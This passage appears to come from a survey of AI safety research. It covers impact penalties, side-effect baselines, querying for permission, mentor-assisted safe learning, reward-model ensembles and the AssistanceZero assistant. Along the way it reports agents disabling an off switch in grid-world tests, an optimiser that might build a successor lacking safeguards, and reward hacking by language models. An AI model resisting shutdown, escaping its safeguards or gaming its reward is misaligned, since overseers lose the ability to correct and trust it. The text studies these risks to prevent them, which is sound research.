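| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

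The version that passed every test predicted the effects of its actions perfectly and looked several steps ahead. A simpler version failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for only one step. It assumed it could still disable the switch on the next step, so waiting made little difference. With the paper's settings, this reduces the measured change in an auxiliary reward for staying on from 250 to 1.

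Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough. This supports their claim that options useful for one goal are often useful for others. But a real kitchen has far more possible states than these grids, and most of them differ in ways nobody cares about, such as where the dust lies. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps using human feedback, but the penalty would then require some knowledge of human preferences.

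### What to compare with

A penalty needs a baseline, and the choices that researchers have tried can each encourage bad behaviour:

| Baseline | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | Taking a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| What would have happened if the machine had never acted | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward, then putting it back so that it breaks |
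| What would happen if the machine did nothing on this step | Leaving a door open so that the wind knocks over a vase |

A robot penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state has a reason to stop a customer from eating a meal. If the robot is instead compared with what would have happened had it never acted, rescuing a vase that would have broken incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. Comparing each step with doing nothing on that step fixes this, because the robot incurs the penalty only once. But suppose a robot opens the door to leave a house, and a vase will break if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door, even if it looked ahead and incurred a penalty when it opened it.

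The 2018 paper favours the step-by-step baseline. The 2020 paper recommends a baseline in which the robot did nothing from the start, which makes the robot close the door but can bring back the problem with the rescued vase. That problem disappears if the penalty counts only lost options and ignores how long the remaining ones take to reach, since an intact vase can still be broken later. Closing the door and breaking the rescued vase both undo effects of the robot's earlier actions, and a penalty that contains no information about preferences can't directly distinguish which of them people want.

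### Small harms and emergencies

An impact penalty discourages damage but doesn't limit the total. If the dam agent manages a hundred streams, and diverting each one gains 10 and incurs a penalty of 6, it will divert them all. People might accept losing one wetland but not the last one. With a step-by-step baseline, however, the agent treats the ninety-nine dry streams as the default when it decides about the hundredth. Comparing with the original landscape would count the earlier losses, but to stop the agent, designers would also need either a fixed limit on total damage or a penalty that grows faster than the damage.

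Emergencies are harder because doing nothing may be catastrophic. Suppose a flood will burst a dam unless the agent opens a sluice. The agent could collect 10 from each auxiliary reward if the dam holds, but only 1 if it bursts. The attainable utility formula divides the change in each reward, 9, by the baseline for doing nothing, 1. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty for opening the sluice is about 6. On a calm day the baseline is 10, so causing the dam to burst would incur a penalty of only about 0.6.

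Turner and colleagues allow designers to use a different scale, and a fixed one would make the two penalties equal. The agent would still have a reason not to save the dam. Penalising only losses removes this reason, but in the grid worlds it also led agents to disable the off switch.

A penalty on losses alone also allows a machine to behave carelessly in an emergency. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Since almost anything is better than a crash, the car incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the passengers. Similarly, the dam agent could open the sluice far wider than necessary and flood a few farms without penalty, because the burst would have flooded them anyway.

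The obvious remedy is a better baseline, such as following the road, but what counts as a safe default depends on the task. The 2020 paper treats the baseline as what happens by default, safe or not, so bad outcomes the agent didn't cause don't count as side effects. This definition is reasonable, but under it a machine can avoid every side effect and still allow a catastrophe it could have prevented.

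The economic argument also changes when waiting is dangerous. In the two-period example, suppose waiting a year risks a flood as bad as losing the valley, and diverting the river now would prevent the flood. If the flood's probability is above about 0.4%, the agent should divert the river without waiting for the survey.

### Preferences in the state of the world

A machine could better judge which changes matter by looking at what people have already preserved. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, note that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet that lies on a short route across a room. People must have been walking around the carpet, so the robot should too.

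The method calculates how probable the current state would be under each candidate reward function, taking into account everything a person could have done before the robot arrived. Suppose that someone who didn't care about a vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who cared would never break it. If the vase is still intact after 30 days, a robot that started out undecided should be about 96% sure that the person cares.

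The same reasoning could protect the valley. Suppose that people have been able to divert the river for a century, and that residents who cared only about water and power would have had a 30% chance of doing so in each decade. Since the river still runs through the valley, the probability that residents value the valley rises from 0.5% to about 15%. Even a machine that just averages over what residents might value would then leave the river alone.

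Shah and colleagues tested their method in small simulated environments:

- A toy train moved around a track. A robot that penalised every change from the initial state broke the train to keep it in place. The new method inferred that the train's position didn't matter but that breaking it did.
- A basket of apples stood near some trees. The robot had no stated task, but it inferred that the owner wanted apples and started to pick them.
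- A train needed batteries to keep running. The robot's instructions didn't mention this, but one battery was gone and the train still worked, so it inferred that it should use the other one. Relative reachability treated using up a battery as damage.
- A vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. Her behaviour revealed nothing about it, and the robot broke it. The robots with impact penalties avoided it.

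The last result shows where option preservation is still useful. If nobody could have diverted the river before the dam was built, its current course is no evidence that anyone values the valley. The world also contains things that people dislike but could not change, such as a polluted lake. A robot that overestimates people's power would infer that they wanted the pollution. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their robot unrealistic advantages, including a complete model of how its environment worked and a hand-written list of relevant features.

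### Asking which changes are allowed

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The machine knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It treats any feature it is unsure about as forbidden until a person says otherwise.

Asking about everything would be tedious, so the machine first works out which answers could matter. It finds the best plan assuming it may change any of the uncertain features, then forbids itself to change some of the features that this plan changes, and plans again. It repeats this until its plans change no new features. In the main example, a robot has to reach a switch. It may need to ask about a carpet, two boxes and a door, but never about another box and door that no good route involves.

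If the machine can ask only a few questions, it chooses those with the smallest worst-case regret. For example, the robot might have a permitted route that takes 20 minutes, a route across the carpet that takes 5, and a route through a closed door that takes 12. It can ask about either the carpet or the door. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door was allowed, so it loses 8 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was allowed, so it loses 15. It therefore asks about the carpet.

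In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their method found the best questions by this standard, and did so faster than an exhaustive search. A bad question can waste time, but it can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. Worst-case reasoning is therefore less dangerous here than when the robot uses it to choose actions.

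A dam agent of this kind would ask before moving the river even if it had only 0.05% doubt, whereas the expected-value maximiser would have stopped asking. But it would also need permission to open the sluice during a flood, unless someone had already granted it. The method protects only features on the list, so if the list omits the valley, the agent can't ask about it. If the list is very detailed, every useful plan may change something forbidden. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same researchers, addresses the case where the machine has no permitted plan. The method aims to find a safe plan with as few questions as possible, or prove that none exists.

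### Language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to agents built on language models. Calculating what such an agent could achieve under many reward functions is impractical, so the method uses other models as overseers. Each overseer scores every available action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

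Designers can choose a target for how often violations may occur instead of guessing λ, which then rises after each violation and falls after each acceptable action. With a target of 10% and the settings in the experiment, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and an acceptable action lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one action in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target if the baseline action is always safe, the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives, and the system observes violations correctly.

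They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain rewards by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, the averages over ten runs were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
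| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The penalty clearly reduced violations, though rewards varied too much between runs for small differences to mean much. The result is only indirect evidence about keeping options open, because the overseers judged things like harm and honesty, not what the agent would still be able to do later. The game also had no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was whichever action separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 judged to have the fewest violations. The agent therefore always had an alternative that was safe by the same measure the test used to count violations. By contrast, an agent at the dam would need someone to identify the safe action during a flood.

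Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits frequent violations better than very rare catastrophes. A 5% target permits about 50 violations in 1,000 actions, and λ rises only after a violation. The method can make an agent lie less often over the course of a game, but it can't restore a valley the agent has already destroyed.

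## Guarantees for machines that ask for help

A method that tightens its penalty only after a violation can't learn without violations. Most machine learning has the same limitation, because a learner finds out what an action does by trying it. Several researchers have proved that a machine can learn to act well without trying everything if it can ask a mentor what to do or safely do nothing. The proofs differ in their assumptions, how much safety they provide, and how much the machine must ask.

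### Why trial and error fails

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 every time. The second leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. In another environment, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent can't tell the environments apart until it acts, so any rule that does well in one does badly in the other. An agent that picks at random has an even chance of losing all the reward it could have received.

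Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and list the ways learning theory usually avoids it. Some researchers return the agent to its starting point after every attempt. Others assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Still others compare the agent with an ideal agent in the same states, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because nothing it could do there would be better.

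Insisting on the best possible behaviour makes the problem worse. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that, in fully general environments, an agent that is certain to learn the optimal policy eventually must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues judge an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes the risks, so it relies on the mentor's answers in similar situations. Let μₜ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t by taking action y in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. The assumption, called local generalisation, is that for some number L and any two situations x and x′,

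|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Suppose L is 0.1 and conditions at the dam this morning differ from yesterday morning's by 0.02 on the scale used to compare them. Repeating the sluice setting that the mentor chose yesterday then adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

A mentor and this assumption are not enough to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks questions in an ever smaller share of the rounds, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in any other. If L is 1, the wrong action has an average risk of only 0.0025%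 per round. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Over the million rounds, the risks add up to about 11, which leaves the agent roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent fails because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that it belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their agent works as follows:

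1. It gives a weight to each of many candidate policies, and lowers the weight of those that the mentor's answers contradict.
2. In each round, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and notes the action that the candidate recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the situation is similar enough, the agent takes the action.
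4. If not, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time, which keeps the weights accurate.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done, and the similarity check limits the harm of each departure. If there are 20 departures and each adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total added risk is at most 2 points.

As the planned number of rounds grows, the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both fall to zero. The risk falls because the agent uses a stricter standard of similarity for a longer run. How fast both fall depends on n, the number of features needed to describe a situation. The next table gives the main terms of the bounds for a run of a million rounds. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how quickly the guarantee weakens.

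| Features (n) | Added risk, T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Questions, T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 251,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |
| 100 | 93% | 966,000 |

With ten features, the run would have to last 10^42 rounds to bring the first figure down to 1%. The theorem shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but it guarantees very little for a machine whose input is camera images.

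### When an action changes everything after it

The 2024 guarantee covers only safety, and it compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent encounters. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects, and the 2025 paper proves that it can.

In the newer paper, the mentor and the agent start from the same point and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent loses the full reward in every later round. The algorithm has the same basic structure as before, and the proof relies on its safety guarantee covering every payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose a payoff function that measures the agent's chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would have. If the guarantee limits the total added risk to r, the agent loses at most (T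 + 1) × r in reward over T rounds. With 10,000 rounds and an r of 0.1%, that is about ten rounds' worth of reward.

Over T rounds with n features, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). As a share of the rounds, both tend to zero, but with ten features and a million rounds the share is still about 53%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that much of this asking is avoidable, because their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only from its questions, whereas a real agent could start with a large set of recorded examples.

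### Learning to do better than the mentor

Unlike an agent that imitates its mentor, Kosoy's agent can be expected to surpass the mentor, because it knows the reward function and uses the mentor mainly to find out which actions are safe. It doesn't know how its environment works or how the mentor behaves, but it has a finite list of hypotheses about both. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action.

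At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If so, the action is safe, since the mentor avoids traps. If even one hypothesis rules that out, the agent lets the mentor decide and learns from what the mentor does.

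For an agent that plans about 10,000 steps ahead, the main terms of Kosoy's bounds are 1,000 steps' worth of lost reward and ten questions. But the bounds also depend on the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound on lost reward is uninformative until the agent plans about 10^18 steps ahead, unless an unspecified constant in the theorem is very small.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

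In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove the mentor and let the agent safely do nothing. In each round, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a routine prepared in advance. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The routine works in familiar conditions, and its reward changes only gradually as conditions become less familiar.

One theorem shows that an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Another shows that no agent, however cautious, can be sure of doing well if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, because trying the routine even once could be ruinous and never trying it could mean missing a gain in every round.

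Between these extremes, the agent draws a boundary around the familiar conditions and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it commits to the routine unless it has found that the routine does harm in similar conditions. The boundary lies at a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single experiment loses at most about 14, which the agent can make up later. When conditions come from a fixed distribution, the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

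The boundary moves outwards as the run gets longer, so the agent will risk larger losses if it has more time to recover them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model can therefore be repaired in a long enough run. They suggest studying traps instead.

Abstaining also has to be safe everywhere, which rules out the dam agent if it would leave the sluices closed during a flood.

### Assuming the worst among the likely worlds

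The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) holds a probability distribution over world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. This method doesn't require measuring how similar two situations are.

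Suppose the dam agent has four models, and rewards run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Probability | Divert | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 22% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 6% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.9, the agent considers only A and B. Diverting the river is then worth at least 0.8, so the agent diverts it. With β at 0.95, it also considers C and does not divert the river. It ignores D in both cases. The original dam agent, with its 0.5% doubt, would therefore need a β of at least 0.995 for this kind of pessimism to make any difference.

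Because pessimism discourages exploring, the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor. In each round, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

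The safety theorem shows that, for any event up to a chosen level of complexity, designers can set up the agent so that it will very probably never cause the event for the first time, even if they don't know which event to worry about. For any event that has never happened, some world-model matches the record so far but predicts terrible rewards after the event. Since this model has predicted everything correctly, evidence can't lower its probability relative to the true model, so a high enough β keeps it under consideration.

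### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar result from an agent that maximises expected value. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds where the reward can be −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new.

Suppose the agent gives a probability p to receiving −L from now on. The rewards are otherwise at most 1, so its expected value is at most

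(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1)p.

This falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1), or 0.2% if L is 999. Two triggers hand control to a mentor:

- **Safety trigger.** If the agent's best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
- **Random trigger.** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a mentor takes over for about ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. This lets the agent see what the mentor's approach achieves.

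In a made-up run at the dam, each step is one day, L is 999, γ is 0.99 and an engineer is the only mentor. An ordinary day gives a reward of 0.8.

| Day | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A 5% chance of −999 from now on, so its best plan is worth about −49 | The safety trigger fires and the engineer acts |
| 1,000 | After many good days, a 0.01% chance, so its best plan is worth about 0.70 | Neither trigger fires and the agent acts |
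| 1,001 | Much the same | The random trigger, which has a 10% chance, fires and the engineer acts for about 115 days |
| 1,116 | Diverting the river would pay 1 a day but has a 0.5% chance of −999, so it is worth about −4. Keeping the river is still worth about 0.70 | The agent keeps the river |
| 1,300 | A crack appears in the dam. Every plan now has at least a 1% chance of −999, so the best is worth about −9 | The safety trigger fires, and the engineer acts each day until the expected value rises above −1 |

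On day 1,116, the agent avoids the diversion without help because its calculation includes the possible loss. It needs the trigger on day 1,300, when no plan looks good.

The random trigger slowly becomes less frequent. With this discount factor, the engineer chooses about 93% of the actions around day 1,000, 70% around day one million and 26% around day one billion. An agent that gave less weight to future rewards would need less supervision.

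Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The number of steps at which it falls noticeably short grows no faster than about T^(2/3+ε), for any small positive ε. They call this rate the order of the agent's regret, although their theorem bounds the squares of the shortfalls and the number of such steps, not the sum of the shortfalls.

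The safety theorem applies to events that a computer program can recognise from the history up to and including the agent's latest action. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the optimising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. A larger L extends the protection to more occurrences. If L is a hundred times the minimum, the optimiser can't cause any of the first nine, even if a mentor causes some of them.

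The theorem guarantees less if the harm appears only in later observations. If the valley dries up two years after a decision that looked ordinary, the mentor takes control only then, which may be too late.

The safety and performance guarantees also conflict. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L required for safety, so a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, needs an L above 10^301. But a larger L weakens the performance bound, which includes a term that grows with the square of L. Even with L at 999, the bound is uninformative until the agent has run for more than 2 × 10^20 steps. The agent may do far better than the bound, and a smaller L may be enough in practice, but the theorems don't establish either.

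### Which uncertainty the theorems cover

The dam agent might not know whether the river's new course would flood a village. This is uncertainty about the world, and a survey of the land could resolve it. Or the agent might know exactly where the water would go, but not whether the residents would mind losing the valley. A survey of the land wouldn't help then, because the uncertainty is about preferences.

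| Work | What the machine doesn't know | What it relies on | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Which actions are catastrophic | Similar situations call for similar actions | Nearly as safe as the mentor | Many questions when situations are complex |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Rewards and the effects of actions | The same, applied to where actions lead | Nearly as much reward as the mentor | The same |
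| Kosoy | How the environment and the mentor behave | A known reward and a mentor who avoids traps | Nearly the best possible reward | A short list of hypotheses |
| Liaw and Plaut | Where a routine does harm | Doing nothing is safe | Average shortfall tends to zero | Missed gains in unfamiliar conditions |
| Cohen and Hutter | Which world-model is true | The true model is among the candidates | Probably causes no unprecedented event | Intractable calculation |
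| Ebtekar and Cohen | Which world-model is true | The same, with safe mentors | The optimiser is never first to cause a simple event | Uncomputable, and avoids good novelty too |

The robot in the assistance game has a probability distribution over the true reward, but none of these machines does. Kosoy's agent is uncertain only about the world and the mentor's behaviour. If its reward function doesn't include the valley, it treats drying out the valley as harmless, though it still asks for help before doing anything the mentor might never do.

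The agents in Cohen and Hutter and in Ebtekar and Cohen are uncertain about the reward signal they will receive, which isn't the same as what people want. If the residents' distress never affects the signal, experience can't teach these agents about it. They still have some protection, because diverting the river for the first time would break a precedent. Liaw and Plaut's agent also learns from a reward signal but has no such protection inside its boundary.

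The two papers on asking for help in unfamiliar situations come closest to covering unknown preferences. Their agents never see a reward and learn from a mentor whose actions already take account of what people value. But the measure of similarity between situations still depends on knowledge of preferences. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description would have to treat the two spots as very different.

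The same problem arises with values. Suppose an agent describes valleys only by their rainfall, soil and population. Two valleys match on all three, but one contains a burial ground. If the mentor once approved flooding the ordinary valley, the agent will flood the one with the burial ground without asking. The agent's description has to reflect every difference that matters to people, though it doesn't need to list everything they value. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a milder version of this problem, because it treats flooding the burial ground as new only if a short enough program can pick that event out from the agent's record.

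### A safe mentor who is available and understands

Every guarantee that involves a mentor is limited by how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 10% chance of disaster, an agent that is nearly as safe has about a 10% chance too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

A mentor's job is in one respect easier than that of the person in the off-switch game, who has to judge the machine's plan, which may be strange or hard to follow. A mentor only has to do what they would ordinarily do. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone might not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, yet would never carry it out themselves, because it is too complicated to do by accident. For example, a dam engineer can be a safe mentor without being able to check a plan that involves ten thousand valve settings.

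A mentor may have to take over in a situation that they would never have got into themselves. A surgeon who is safe when performing a whole operation may not be safe when a machine hands over halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to remain safe when they take over in situations created by other policies.

Most of these models also assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. A driver who has been reading for an hour can't take over a car in half a second, and the rarer the questions become, the less prepared the driver will be. Liaw and Plaut add that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. A machine could ask for help and abstain until someone answers, but only where abstaining is safe.

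The mentor must also understand the question. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent fully observes the situation and that the mentor's action depends on that same situation. In the earlier example about deleting files, the person couldn't see which type of code the machine had, and gave answers that were right on average but wrong for that code. An agent that records such an answer as the mentor's choice for "type A code" will repeat the mistake in every similar case.

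Like the robot that asks which side effects are allowed, Plaut's and Kosoy's agents ask because a fixed rule requires it, not because they expect the answer to be worth the trouble. Plaut's agents ask less often as they learn, but only about situations that resemble ones where the mentor has already acted.

A rule protects people only while it remains in force. The optimiser in Golden Handcuffs plans as if a mentor would never take over, so it has no direct reason to prevent a takeover. However, Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same safeguards, and a mentor who overrides the original machine may be unable to stop the successor.

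### Whether anyone could build these machines

The strongest safety theorems describe machines that no computer could run. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent considers every environment that a program could generate, and no program can calculate the resulting probabilities exactly. Cohen and Hutter allow a smaller set of world-models, but they can't ensure that the calculation is feasible in general. The safety proof also depends on the breadth of the prior, because the agent must always consider it possible that something new will end in disaster. A practical version with a narrower prior might exclude the hypothesis that would have made it cautious.

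The agents that ask in unfamiliar situations are at least computable, but Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to construct a large set of candidate policies, which takes a great deal of computation, and measure the distance between situations perfectly. The second requirement amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the detector misses a case, the agent acts without asking.

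Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate their agent, because some recent work suggests that such networks also favour simple explanations. They say experiments are needed to find out whether designers can strike an acceptable balance between performance and safety. A network that earns good rewards in tests might still underestimate the probability of disasters it has never seen, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal this.

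## How today's language models compare with the theory

Developers build today's language models differently from any of these agents. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then learns from human feedback which answers people prefer. None of these steps gives it an explicit probability distribution over what people want. A model could still behave like an uncertain machine if its training happened to reward asking questions and acting cautiously, so the comparison with the theory depends on how the training works and on what models do in tests.

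### How comparisons become a single score

In the last training step, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that annotators choose answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

As Hahami and colleagues describe, developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, subject to a KL penalty.

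Suppose 70% of annotators choose A over B. The best-fitting gap between the scores for A and B is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether developers collected ten choices or ten thousand. It is also the same whether every annotator leaned slightly towards A, or 70% firmly wanted A and the rest firmly wanted B.

This loss may not matter when a machine picks the best of several finished answers, because a machine that averages over possible rewards needs only the average. It does matter when the machine has to judge an answer by its worst cases or decide whether a question is worth asking.

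A language model trained on a single score can still learn to ask questions. If annotators prefer a good question to a wrong guess, the reward model will score the question higher. However, annotators usually judge one response at a time, and the benefit of a question appears only after the person has replied. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this kind of training therefore discourages models from asking clarifying questions or hedging their answers.

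### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can keep some of the uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues studied three ways of combining the scores in 2023. One takes the average. Another takes the lowest score, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains why this helps: the language model can't exploit an error unless every reward model overrates the answer. The remaining method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. In a made-up example with a multiple of 0.1:

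| | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Answer Y | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One faulty reward model is enough to make the average prefer X. Both of the cautious rules prefer Y.

Coste and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the main difficulty, which is that all members share some faults even when they are pretrained separately. These ensembles still do better than ones whose members share pretraining and differ only in the final stage.

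Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.84, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to about 0.80.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is also a poor predictor of the ensemble's errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, who used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people next. This worked no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members having come from the same language model.

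More recently, researchers have mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation or are more varied. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), one group attached several small output layers to a shared network, and another found that ensembles resist exploitation better when their members also adjust a few extra weights inside the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds the uncertainty into the language model's training objective.

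These methods seem useful when one reward model makes an error that the others don't, but they offer much less protection when the training comparisons leave out something important. Five reward models trained on comparisons that never involved a valley could all give a high score to diverting the river, and their agreement would look like confidence.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

An ensemble adds uncertainty to the usual method of training. Laidlaw and colleagues, a group at Berkeley that includes Russell, instead trained an assistant by solving an assistance game. The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A person and the assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Both players receive 1 point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point for each mistake.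 There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO failed at this. The shared reward also depended on what the person did, so it was a very noisy measure of the assistant's performance. Early in training, the assistant mainly learned that placing or breaking blocks usually loses points, so it built almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, along with other adjustments, helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because it might give an assistant a reason to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

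The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict what the person will do next and how likely each type of block is at each position in the plan. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then simulates possible moves and scores them by their average reward over the predicted plans. The assistant therefore maximises expected value using an approximate posterior, much like the robot in the theory.

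Training also required a simulated person. To choose one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building toy houses and compared eight models of human behaviour. The two models that assumed people build almost optimally were the worst at predicting real moves, and assistants trained with them did worst overall. The theory's warning about misjudging how people choose evidently applies here. The model they chose combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

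They compared the finished assistant with two others. One had learned to predict human builders, as a code-completion tool predicts programmers. The other had then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With the simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Person's actions | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
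| Prediction, then imitation | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero could infer the mistake and break the other misplaced blocks.

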